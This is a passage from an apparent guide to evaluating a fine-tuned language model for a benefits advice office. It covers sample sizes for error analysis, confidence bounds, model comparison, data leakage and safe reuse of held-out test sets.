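In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) advise reviewing at least 100 records and continuing until further records stop revealing new failure types or changing the existing ones. Strick van Linschoten reports that Husain called 100 "just a magic number" to get people started. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* traces the stopping rule to a 1967 book by the sociologists Glaser and Strauss, who called it theoretical saturation.

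*Open-ended interview questions and saturation* cites research in which 12 to 16 interviews were enough to reach saturation. But one interview can touch on dozens of themes, while most of the office's outputs contain no error. A random sample of a hundred questions from the public would produce about five failures, too few to sort into types. The saturation rule works better for a new product that fails often.

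A failure type that affects a share f of questions is absent from n random outputs with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

For wrong deadlines, f is 1.15%, so the chance of seeing none in 100 outputs is 31%. The office could easily have read all 100 and missed the most harmful fault. For an error type that affects one question in a thousand, the chance of missing it is 90%, and the office would need to read about 3,000 random outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

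*(I Can’t Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017) supports the same conclusion with simulations of how many sources a researcher must sample from a population of 5,000 to see every theme at least once. Under random sampling, the number ranged from fewer than 10 to more than 4,000, and it depended much more on how rare the themes were than on how many there were. If the researcher could choose sources that each added something new, about 50 were enough even when themes were rare.

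This supports Husain and Shankar's advice to start with a varied selection, but counts from such a selection can't be used to estimate how common each type of failure is. They also suggest that, after the first 30 records, a software agent should look for more cases of the failures already described. Such a search tends to return familiar failures, so it may find no new types only because of how the agent searched. Adding some randomly chosen outputs near the end would guard against this.

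A stricter stopping rule helps only a little. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of AI agents that repair code, stopped reviewing records when two consecutive batches of 50 produced no new codes (category labels). A category present in 1% of the records would still be absent from both batches 37% of the time.

A better guide is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which *STADS* (2018) applies to software testing, takes the chance that the next case will be of an unseen type to be

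(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of cases)

Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking the Enigma cipher. If six of the office's eight "other" errors were each the only one of their type, the estimate would be that about 6/36, or 17%, of further failures from the same mix of questions would be of a type nobody at the office had seen.

The estimate is rough when there are few cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on its error for N random cases, which holds with probability at least 1 − γ:

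error ≤ 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

At 95% confidence, the bound is 16 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 87 points for 36, so it guarantees almost nothing for the office. The typical error is smaller than this worst case, but a few dozen failures still can't show that a list of failure types is complete.

### Automated searches for weak groups

A program can also search for groups of inputs, called slices, on which the model does badly. *Domino* (2022) defines the task as finding groups that an expert would recognise as a single concept and on which the model performs worse than on other inputs by some chosen margin. Without the requirement for a single concept, a program could just return the set of all failures, which has an error rate of 100% but explains nothing. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) adds that the search, like any other test, needs examples from outside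 the training set.

Some programs try combinations of recorded properties, such as the length of a message and the month it arrived, to find groups with many errors. Others turn each input into a list of numbers that reflects its content and look for clusters with many errors. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that such clusters can mislead, because the model often does no worse on all inputs of that kind than on other inputs. Suppose a program returns four failed messages, all about lodgers. The office might conclude that the model can't handle messages about lodgers, even though the model answered 40 others well in the same test. To check, someone has to collect every message on the subject and calculate the failure rate.

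False patterns are an even bigger problem. Suppose the office records 40 properties of each message, none of them related to the model's errors, and tests each one at the usual 5% significance level. It should expect two false patterns, and if the tests are independent, there is an 87% chance of at least one. Testing all 780 pairs of properties would produce about 39 more.

*A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) describes two standards for controlling this. The familywise error rate is the probability of reporting even one false pattern. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false patterns among those reported, which is less strict. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure aims to keep the false discovery rate below a limit q. It arranges the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most q × r/m, and reports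 the first r patterns. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the property had no connection with errors.)

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which had answered 56 of 115 questions about long documents correctly. In the part of the data used for the search, 20 of 34 properties were associated with a difference in error rate of at least 10 percentage points. Only one of the 20 passed an ordinary significance test (p = 0.008), and none passed after correction for multiple comparisons with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. That one property was text dense in names and similar phrases, where the error rate was 36 points lower. On questions kept out of the search, the difference shrank to 5 points.

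JANUS, a method from Repantis and colleagues, shuffles the yes-or-no labels for each property among the examples and leaves the errors where they are. Any difference in error rate between the two labels is then due to chance, so the real labels have to produce a larger one. The property must also produce a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction on examples set aside for checking. In a test made deliberately hard in places, questions that needed three table lookups had an error rate of 65%, compared with 7.5% for those that needed one. JANUS confirmed six patterns, but five of them involved long lookups and probably describe the same weakness.

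JANUS also misses real patterns. In simulations with samples of this size, it confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and the difference had to be at least 36 points for JANUS to confirm it about 80% of the time. The model could therefore have quite large weaknesses on the long documents even though JANUS confirmed no patterns there. JANUS confirmed the same patterns as the standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with the same limit, and it reported false patterns more often when there were no real patterns to find, so the office has little reason to prefer it.

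The model failed on 20% of urgent questions and 3% of routine ones. This comparison needs no such correction, because staff defined the two groups before the model answered anything, so nobody chose them for having many failures.

### Language models as error analysts

Language models can now do most of this work cheaply. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, built a system called AutoTraceGT in which language models write the notes, group them and revise the groups after each batch. They compared its failure types with lists that experts had made for three sets of agent tasks. AutoTraceGT recovered 75% of the experts' types for simulated household tasks, 74% for research tasks and 91% for online shopping. (These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 15, 11 and 10 expert types in the same table, so they are best read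 as approximate.)

AutoTraceGT did less well on individual cases. On the research tasks, its types covered the experts' explanations for only 58% of the failures. It also found some behaviour missing from the experts' lists, such as announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out. Two people reviewed all 17 of its extra types and judged every one to be real behaviour, and both considered 14 of them failures. A complete set of types cost less than $2 to produce in the three cases for which Lu and colleagues give a price. They recommend treating the types as hypotheses for people to review.

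Models can also group failures in ways that hide what needs fixing. hamel.dev gives the example of grouping "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under "login issues", although they need different repairs. The office could similarly overlook its most dangerous type of failure if a model grouped wrong deadlines with correct but clumsily worded ones. The 2026 study *Reading, Not Thinking* divided the work reasonably. GPT-5.2 proposed 415 labels for 1,000 errors, people reviewed every change it suggested, and a human expert did the final grouping. Husain and Shankar recommend that the expert read the first 30 records without a model's help, because early suggestions from a model can bias what the expert notices.

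Applying an agreed list of error types to new failures is a separate task, and the results vary widely. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), GPT-5.4 labelled the symptom, cause, outcome and resolution in 16,118 records of trouble between programmers and AI agents. Its labels matched the experts' 82% of the time on average. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about investment, had worse results with automatic detectors. Experts found "temporal conflation", roughly mixing up time periods, in 22 of 200 answers. The detector flagged 14 answers, 11 of them correctly, so its count would have given a rate of 7% instead of 11%. For another error type, automatic detection found only 22% of the cases.

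Poor agreement between a model and human raters may be due to the model's instructions. In Beesetty's study, Claude Sonnet 5 and native speakers agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (a kappa of 0.93), but their agreement on the error type "compositional collapse" was barely better than chance (0.09). Beesetty needed a second group of native speakers to tell whether the category or the prompt was at fault. The second group agreed with the first fairly well (0.66), and when Claude received the instructions written for people, its agreement with the second group rose to 0.64. These last two figures leave out the cases that a rater marked "unclear".

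The same study shows that a model used to analyze errors can attribute a flaw in the question to the model that answered it. One problem asked what share of some puppies had spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the statement that 702 of them were spotted, so the text supported an answer of 11%, but the reference answer was still 89%. The models answered 11%, and Claude classified 27 of 32 such cases as compositional collapse. The two groups of native speakers did so in only 4 and 8 cases, and one reviewer pointed out that the statement about spots was missing.

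*Verifying the Verifiers* tested whether models could tell an agent's failure from a defect in a programming task, and found the opposite bias in some of them. Weaker models too often attributed failures to the task, but the best system nearly matched human agreement (a kappa of 0.83, compared with 0.93 between people). If the office uses a model for this, an expert should check some of its verdicts of agent failure and some of its verdicts of task defect.

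### Testing a suspected cause

Error analysis shows what the model did, but any explanation of why is a guess until someone tests it. For example, two different explanations could fit all 14 wrong deadlines on urgent questions. The engineer might suspect that the model learned to repeat the one-month limit for appeals, because most of the training pairs mention it. A benefits adviser might suspect that the model overlooks the date of the letter, because worried tenants often put it at the end of a long account.

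The engineer can test the adviser's idea by taking new urgent messages and making two altered versions of each, one with the date moved to the beginning and one with an unimportant sentence moved instead. The second altered version serves as the baseline, as in the gender bias tests described earlier. If the model gets fewer deadlines wrong only when the date moves, the date's position is at least part of the cause.

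To test this idea, the engineer needs to train one version of the model without the suspected pairs and another without an equal number of randomly chosen pairs, because removing any data can change a model. Each version needs several training runs, since two runs on the same data can also differ. The engineer should also check ordinary appeals questions, because removing the pairs might eliminate "one month" from the model's answers even where it is correct.

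Plausible explanations often fail such tests. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to explain why AI agents had failed at various tasks, then tested explanations on new tasks that kept the supposed trigger but changed the subject, data or format. Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage, 48 described an error that didn't recur in any new task. Only 20 counted as recurring faults, which meant that the error recurred in at least two-thirds of the new tasks and that there were at least three of them. For another 26, the error recurred less often, and the remaining 25 had too few tests for a verdict.

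Even the 20 successes don't fully establish a cause, because the experiment had no matching tasks without the trigger. An agent that often forgets to save its work would also forget in the new tasks, even if the supposed trigger had no effect. People accepted 90% of ProbeAgent's descriptions after comparing them with the failures, but this shows only that the descriptions fitted what had happened.

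A repair can also work when the explanation behind it is wrong. If the engineer instructs the model to ask for the letter's date before giving a deadline, wrong deadlines may become rarer whether the training pairs or the layout of the messages caused them. The office may be satisfied with that, but it still wouldn't know whether to rewrite its training pairs.

Asking the 14 failed questions again is a poor test of any repair, because the model's answers vary between attempts. Suppose 28 of the 100 urgent questions each had an even chance of getting a wrong deadline. About 14 would get a wrong deadline on the first attempt, and about seven of those would get the right deadline on the second, even if the model hadn't changed. The engineer may also have fitted the repair to those questions, a form of overfitting that a later section covers.

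The engineer therefore needs new questions to test the repair. With 100 new urgent questions, a fall from 14 wrong deadlines to 4 would be larger than the margin of error on the difference, which is about 8 points, but a fall to 7 would not. Giving the same new questions to the old and new versions usually narrows the margin. If the engineer changes the base model instead, the old list of failure types may be a poor guide to the new model's errors. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, a stronger OpenAI model failed only 17% to 20% of the questions that weaker ones had failed.

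The new questions should include routine ones, even if the repair concerns only urgent cases. A repair that removed every wrong deadline would lower the overall failure rate by 1.15 percentage points, but if it also raised the failure rate on routine questions from 3% to 5%, that would add 1.6 points.

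## What a score on held-out data guarantees

Error analysis can show what to repair, but the councillors will also want a failure rate they can rely on. Suppose the office draws 1,000 questions at random from everything the public sends, and nobody has used any of them to train, choose or repair the model. Experts judge 49 of the model's answers to be failures, a rate of 4.9%. The rate over the whole target population, R, is probably a little higher or lower. Under certain conditions, a short calculation bounds the likely difference.

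### Hoeffding's bound

Take one model whose parameters no longer change. Let Z be 1 if it fails on a question and 0 if it doesn't, so that Z is 1 with probability R for a question drawn at random. The score M is the average of Z over n questions. Fixing the model first is the key step, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains, because its errors on independently drawn questions are then independent as well. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that, for any margin ε,

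P(|M − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

where P stands for probability.

To prove it, choose any positive number s. If M exceeds R by at least ε, the quantity exp(sn(M − R)) is at least exp(snε). A quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level. Because the questions are independent, the average here is a product of n equal factors, one per question, so

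P(M − R ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−snε) × (E[exp(s(Z − R))])ⁿ

A quantity that always lies between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so each factor is at most exp(s²/8). The right-hand side is then at most exp(−snε + ns²/8). This is lowest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument gives the same bound for scores that are too low, so the bound for errors in either direction is 2exp(−2nε²).

Setting the bound to 5% and solving for the margin gives

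ε = √(ln(40)/(2n))

For 1,000 questions that is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, so the office's failure rate would lie between 0.6% and 9.2%. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) points out that any two of the margin, the confidence and the number of cases determine the third. A margin of one point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 questions. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra questions than narrowing the margin. With the same 1,000 questions, going from 95% to 99% confidence widens the margin only from 4.3 to 5.1 points.

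The 95% describes how reliable the method is over repeated samples. If many offices each drew their own 1,000 questions, at most 5% of them would get a score more than 4.3 points from the true value, and no office could tell from its score alone whether it was among them.

The proof requires that the test questions be drawn independently and at random from the target population, and that they had no influence on the model. Picking the best of many versions by their scores on these questions would break the second condition. The winner's measured error would then tend to be too low, "sometimes substantially", according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

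### Why the quality of the training data doesn't matter here

The proof doesn't depend on the number of parameters, the training algorithm or the 5,000 pairs. A model trained on faultless pairs, a model trained on rumours from a web forum and a program that prints random sentences would get very different scores, but all with the same margin of 4.3 points. The quality of the training data doesn't affect how certain the score is, as long as the test questions stay out of the training set.

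A training score alone guarantees much less. The model depends on the examples that produce the score, so a guarantee has to hold for every model that training could have returned. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) gives the standard formula for linear classifiers, which sort cases into two groups by a weighted sum of their inputs. For a classifier with 20 inputs and 1,000 training examples, the formula allows the true error to exceed the training error by up to 98 percentage points. With 1,000 held-out examples, the same kind of one-sided limit is 3.9 points. The formula is conservative, and the real gap is usually far smaller, but the office couldn't know that its own gap was small without held-out questions.

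The guarantee also applies to only one set of parameters. If the engineer retrains on the same pairs with a different random seed, the result is a different model, and the old score guarantees little about it.

### A narrower interval

Hoeffding's bound allows for the worst case, a failure rate near 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample. When failures are uncommon, the office can do better with the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It contains every value of R that satisfies

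|M − R| ≤ 1.96 × √(R(1 − R)/n)

The range includes every failure rate that would make the observed score unsurprising. For 49 failures in 1,000, solving for the failure rate R gives 3.7% to 6.4%. The office therefore can't promise the councillors a failure rate below 5%, even though it measured 4.9%.

The margin in the earlier test of 400 questions came from a simpler formula, which uses the measured rate instead of R under the square root. Here that formula would give almost the same range, 3.6% to 6.2%. It fails when a model makes no errors, because the margin is then zero even if the test had only ten questions.

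The Wilson interval is an approximation. The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact probabilities and covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, but is somewhat wider. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated small AI tests and found that the Wilson interval was the best choice for a single pass-or-fail score on 15 to 100 cases.

### Rare failures

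Suppose that none of the 1,000 answers contained the dangerous error about court letters. By the earlier formula for rare failure types, a model that makes this error on a share R of questions has a chance of (1 − R)ⁿ of showing none in n. The upper 95% limit is the value of R at which that chance falls to 5%:

R = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 questions the limit is about 0.3%. The clean result is compatible with 30 dangerous answers in every 10,000.

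To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, the office would need about 300,000 questions without a single dangerous answer. One such answer among them would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 100,000, and it would take some 474,000 questions with no second failure to bring it back down. (Hoeffding's bound is hopeless for this purpose. A margin of 1 in 100,000 would need about 15 billion questions.)

The questions also have to be drawn separately from the population. Rewording each of the 1,000 questions 300 times would produce 300,000 trials, but they would show little about situations that the original 1,000 don't include. A grader that misses one dangerous answer in five raises the limit by a quarter, because some of the answers it passed may be dangerous.

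Choosing which questions to test makes the task more manageable. Only about 50 of the 1,000 questions would be urgent, so the limit on the error rate for urgent questions alone is nearly 6%. If the dangerous error can occur only on urgent questions, the office should draw those directly. If 15,000 of them produce no dangerous errors, the limit is 1 in 5,000 urgent questions, or 1 in 100,000 questions overall, since 5% are urgent. Most of the reduction in testing comes from assuming that routine and appeals questions never trigger the error, which the 15,000 trials can't check.

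### Comparing two models

The engineer trains a new version and runs it on the same 1,000 questions. It fails on 34 of them, compared with 49 for the old version, an improvement of 1.5 points. To judge whether this could be luck, the office needs to know how the failures overlap:

| | Old version right | Old version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New version right | 926 | 40 |
| New version wrong | 25 | 9 |

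On 935 questions the two versions did equally well, so these contribute nothing to the difference. The comparison rests on the other 65. If neither version were better overall, each of those 65 would be equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test, published in 1947, measures how far the split departs from that:

z = (40 − 25)/√(40 + 25) ≈ 1.86

The usual threshold for significance at the 5% level is 1.96, so the improvement is not significant at that level. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 3.1 points.

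The same two scores could have been strong evidence. If the new version had failed on 34 of the questions that the old one failed on, and on no others, the split would have been 15 to 0 and z would have been 3.9. Comparing two models well therefore requires the result for each question as well as the two published percentages.

A large test set doesn't help detect the effect of fine-tuning if fine-tuning changes few answers. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about its own tests of fine-tuned models, which used 150 to 198 questions each. Only one overall effect of fine-tuning was significant, about as many as chance would produce. It was a gain of 2.33 points in understanding idioms after training on poetry.

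"Not significant" doesn't mean the two versions are equally good. If the new version is cheaper to run, the office may only want to know that it isn't much worse. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) describes a test for this, called noninferiority testing, in which the evaluator decides beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable. If the office had chosen a margin of one point, the new version would have passed, because the interval excludes a loss that large.

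The office would need a bigger sample to find out whether an improvement of this size is real. If one version is still right and the other wrong on 6.5% of questions, about 2,300 questions would give the office an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 points. Statisticians call this calculation a power analysis.

Comparing many models requires a further correction, for the same reason that searching for patterns in errors does. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. After correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Those three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points, and each would have been significant at the 5% level if tested alone. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, so he couldn't use a paired test,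 which might have shown some of the three gaps to be significant.

### Related cases

Suppose another office builds its test from 200 documents, with five questions about each. If the correlation between results for the same document is 0.3, the earlier formula for repeated messages gives

1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 455

so the test is worth about 455 independent questions. At a failure rate of 4.9%, the margin grows from 1.3 to 2.0 points. Writing more questions about the same documents has little effect, because even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 667 independent ones. Another 200 documents would double the value of the test.

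One can also calculate the margin without estimating a correlation. For each document, take the number of failures f and subtract the number expected from its m questions at the overall rate M. Then

variance of the score = sum over documents of (f − m × M)² / n²

The differences are small when failures are spread evenly across documents, but large when failures are concentrated in a few, which widens the margin. Hong and colleagues extend this method to other measures of performance and to paired comparisons. The method requires many independently chosen documents, none of which dominates the test.

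One can also apply Hoeffding's bound to the average result for each document. With n = 200 documents instead of 1,000 questions, the bound gives a margin of 9.6 points, which holds even if all five answers about a document always succeed or fail together.

An alternative is to resample whole clusters. *MuSeToM* (2026) tests how language models revise beliefs in stories, using 2,415 test records from only 221 stories. It computes confidence intervals from 10,000 artificial samples, each made by drawing stories, rather than single records, at random with replacement. Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster.

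### Advice on error bars

Most of these methods are decades old, but language-model evaluators were slow to use them. In 2024, Evan Miller described how to use clustered standard errors and power calculations in language-model evaluations. Chandrahas, citing that work, reports that accounting for clusters can more than triple the standard error, which reduces precision as much as losing eight of every nine questions would. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

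NAAIMES, an official body, tells evaluators in its 2026 guide to report standard errors, confidence intervals or similar measures, and to use power analysis where possible to decide how many questions to include. It also tells them to adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and 20–30% for the reported result, but notes that the absolute numbers matter more. For example, an office with 400 questions in all would have only 80 to 120 for the reported result, so a measured failure rate of 5% would have a margin of error of four or five percentage points.

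NIST opened draft guidance for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Arawjo, proposals from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals, but such calls often leave the choice of method to evaluators.

The choice of interval method matters for small tests. Many researchers use the bootstrap, which recalculates a score on thousands of random resamples of the test cases. In Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost every setting with fewer than 100 cases. For paired right-or-wrong results, no version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage even with 100 cases. Chandrahas's software attaches a bootstrap interval to every paired comparison, so those intervals should be read with caution when the test is small.

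For larger evaluations, NIST has tried statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model. On three benchmarks and 22 language models, the statistical models gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages did. But they require more assumptions about the data, and the office has little to gain from them because it has only one model to test.

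### Ways of splitting the data

A random split of messages can put related messages in different sets, as with the tenant who sent two letters about one dispute. To avoid this, the engineer splits by person, assigning each tenant at random to the training, validation or test set along with all of that tenant's messages. Splitting by document works the same way.

The right unit for splitting the data depends on the claim the score is meant to support. If the public will ask new questions about the same guidance pages used in training, the test should contain new questions about those pages. Splitting by page would instead measure how well the model answers questions about guidance that was not in its training data, which is harder and, for this office, less relevant.

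When the questions or the rules change over time, a split by date is closer to real use. The University of Edinburgh notes describe the usual order for such data, with the oldest examples in the training set, the next in the validation set and the newest in the test set. The test score is likely to be worse than the validation score, and the drop gives some idea of how quickly the system goes out of date.

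Small datasets pose a different problem, since every example held out is one fewer to train on. In K-fold cross-validation, the engineer divides the data into K parts, often five, and trains K models, each on all the parts but one. The engineer then tests each model on the part it didn't see, so every example serves once as a test. With five parts, the average score describes five models that each trained on four-fifths of the data. The office releases a sixth model, trained on all the data and never tested, so Hoeffding's bound for a fixed model doesn't apply to it.

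The margin of error is also hard to calculate, because any two of the five models share most of their training data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) tested the usual method, which treats the five scores as independent, on about 1,800 datasets. The method's 95% intervals contained the score from a separate half of the data only 55% of the time.

This somewhat overstates the fault, because the score from the separate half was also uncertain, and even a correct interval would have missed it about one time in six. On a rough calculation, the usual intervals cover the true value about 70% of the time, which is still poor. Roth recommends using the standard deviation of the five scores without dividing it by √5, which raised the measured coverage to 87%. Cross-validation is still useful for choosing settings when data is scarce, but the office should base its failure rate on a separate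 test set.

### How much leakage matters

A faulty split is one form of leakage, which occurs when information about the test set reaches training or model selection. Roth cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields by mid-2024. To compare the kinds of leakage, Roth ran a correct procedure on each of 2,047 datasets, then ran the same procedure with one deliberate fault. Most of the datasets were tables with one row per case and a yes-or-no outcome to predict, and the median number of rows was 1,901.

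The measure was AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows how much each fault raised AUC on average.

| Fault | Rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling inputs with averages that include the test rows | 0.000 |
| Choosing which inputs to use before splitting, few inputs per row | 0.001 |
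| The same, with more than one input for every ten rows | 0.018 |
| Replacing each category with its average outcome, test rows included | 0.021 |
| Stopping training according to the test score | 0.008 |
| Keeping the best of ten configurations by test score | 0.040 |
| Keeping the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |
| Copying 10% of the test rows into the training set | 0.013 to 0.026 |
| Splitting at random although the data changes over time | 0.023 |
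| Splitting at random although rows are related | 0.01 |

Rescaling with all the data made no measurable difference, though it is the mistake textbooks warn about most. An average over some 2,000 rows hardly depends on any one of them, and the averages used for rescaling don't use the answers. Replacing each category with its average outcome over all the data had a much larger effect, because that average includes the answers of the test rows. The engineer can avoid both mistakes without extra work by calculating the averages from the training set alone.

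Selection by test score inflated scores the most, though by how much is uncertain. The correct procedure picked one of the configurations at random, so part of the 0.040 difference is the real advantage of a better configuration. Roth uses the result for random seeds as a measure of luck and attributes about 90% of the difference to luck at the median dataset size. But a second experiment with ten seeds found a rise of only 0.016 for random forests (a method that averages many decision trees) and none for logistic regression, which gives the same result every time. By that measure, luck would explain less than half of the difference.

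The evidence on splits is thin. The figure for related rows comes from one dataset of ad clicks. The figure for changes over time comes from 14 datasets, and a random split raised the score in only about 8 of them. The largest effect, in credit-card fraud, was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 on the full data. On 92 sets of currency prices, where past prices do little to help predict future ones, the type of split made almost no difference. A random split can therefore be harmless or seriously misleading, and an engineer can find out which by also splitting the data by date.

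None of the experiments used a language model, and Roth leaves open whether the results apply to text. Copied rows had the smallest effect on simple methods that can't memorise individual cases and the largest on decision trees that can grow until they fit every row. A language model can memorise whole passages, so for the benefit office, near-identical messages in both the training and held-out data are probably a greater danger than any fault in preprocessing.

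## Test sets that are reused or leak into training

In Roth's experiments, keeping the best of several versions by test score inflated results more than any other fault. This happens even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose an engineer trains 20 models, each of which is right on exactly 90% of the target population, and tests them all on 500 cases. Chance moves each score by a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or 1.34 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best score will be about

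90 + 1.87 × 1.34 ≈ 92.5%

The winner is no better than the other 19, and on 500 new cases it would score about 90%.

The inflation grows slowly with the number of models (the best of 1,000 would score about 94%) and shrinks as the number of test cases grows. It is also smaller when the models are similar, because their scores then rise and fall together. If the correlation between any two scores were 0.75, the inflation for the best of 20 would be only 1.25 points.

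The effect could mislead the benefit office's councillors. If 20 versions all had a true failure rate of 4.9% and failed independently, the best-scoring version would fail about 3.6% of the office's 1,000 test questions. Its 95% interval would run from 2.6% to 4.9%, with the true rate at its upper edge.

A correction is easy if the engineer fixes all the candidates before seeing any score. Each of the k models has its own chance of a misleading result, and adding up those chances multiplies Hoeffding's bound by k. The 95% margin becomes

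ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n))

With 500 cases, going from one model to 20 widens the margin from 6.1 to 8.2 points.

### Adaptive reuse

Engineers usually test a version of the model, keep the change if the score improved, and then try another. This is adaptive reuse, which means testing on the same examples again after earlier scores have influenced the model. The later versions depend on the test examples through those scores, so the correction for k models, which assumes a list fixed in advance, no longer applies.

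Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a test set can inflate a score. They generated artificial cases, each with 10,000 random numbers as inputs and a random yes-or-no label, and put 10,000 in a training set and 10,000 in a test set. Because the labels were random, no model could be right more than half the time on new cases. Following a common procedure, a simulated analyst kept only the inputs whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both, then combined those with the strongest correlations into one classifier. With 500 inputs, the classifier scored over 63% on the test set.

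The extra 13 points come from adding up many small coincidences. About one input in 20, or roughly 500 inputs, passes both checks by luck. On the test set, the chance correlation between these inputs and the label averages about 0.015. Together they contribute a signal of 500 × 0.015, or about 7.6, against random variation of √500, or about 22.4. With a signal of 0.34 standard deviations, the combined prediction is right 63% of the time. If the analyst had used the test set only once, Hoeffding's margin would have been 1.4 points.

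In the worst case, adaptive reuse of a test set causes much more error than choosing from a fixed list of models. With a fixed list of k models and n test examples, the error grows in proportion to √(log k/n). Blum and Hardt (2015) prove in *The Ladder* that it can grow in proportion to √(k/n) on an ordinary leaderboard, a public ranking that reports the score of every submission.

### The reusable holdout

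Dwork and colleagues also proposed a way to reuse a test set safely. A program called Thresholdout keeps the test set hidden and answers the engineer's queries as follows:

1. Whoever runs the test chooses a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget, which is the number of times the program may reveal overfitting.
2. The engineer submits a model, and the program calculates its score on the training set and on the test set.
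3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold (to which the program adds a little random noise), the program returns the training score. The engineer learns only that this score is roughly right.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the test score with some noise added and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about people without revealing much about any one of them. Here the noise hides each test case's effect on the answers, so the engineer can't fit a model to the quirks of individual cases.

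On the random data, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and gave valid estimates, though they could be off by up to the threshold of 4 points. But Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in the experiment than their proof requires. By the constants in their theorem, guaranteeing accuracy within 5 points for 100 models, with a budget of one, would take about 5.5 million test cases, and the office has 1,000.

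Hardt (2015) explains in the blog post *The reusable holdout* that the number of times a test set can be used grows roughly as the square of its size. In the theorem, this limit applies to queries that reveal overfitting. Queries that only confirm the training score barely count toward it, and the program can answer an enormous number of them.

This is a problem for fine-tuned language models, because a model trained for several passes over the same 5,000 pairs may do far better on them than on new questions, and nearly every query would then use up some of the budget. The engineer can avoid this by giving the program the validation score instead of the training score, since the proof holds for any first estimate.

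### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method gives up even more information. They designed it for competitions, where a leaderboard needs to show only the best result so far. Expressed in failure rates, it works like this:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, say one percentage point.
2. A participant submits a model, and the program measures its failure rate on the hidden test set.
3. If the rate is lower than the best published one by more than the step, the program rounds it to the nearest whole step and publishes it as the new best.
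4. Otherwise, the program repeats the old best.

Suppose the office's first version has a failure rate of 4.9%, which the program publishes as 5%. The second version fails on 3.4%, more than a point below 5%, so the program publishes 3%. A third version fails on 2.5%, only half a point below 3%, so the engineer sees 3% again and can't tell whether the third version was slightly better or much worse.

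With steps of one point, the published rate can improve only about 100 times, however many models people submit. Because each new model depends only on the published results, development can take only a limited number of paths. Hoeffding's bound applies to every model on every path, and adding up the chances of error gives a guarantee for the whole process. The worst error is proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples, so it hardly changes as k increases.

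Choosing the step size in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. This version publishes an improvement only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new model and the previous best. For the office's two versions, with failure rates of 4.9% and 3.4%, that standard error is about 0.8 points, so the program would publish the 1.5-point improvement even though it isn't significant at the 5% level. The rule is roughly a test at the 15% level, and Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because adaptive reuse violates the test's assumptions.

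They tested this version on simulated submissions designed to mislead a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard quickly became less accurate as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. They also reran 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. The Ladder hardly changed the ranking, but the original competition had shown little overfitting, so this test shows only that the Ladder does little harm, not that it is needed.

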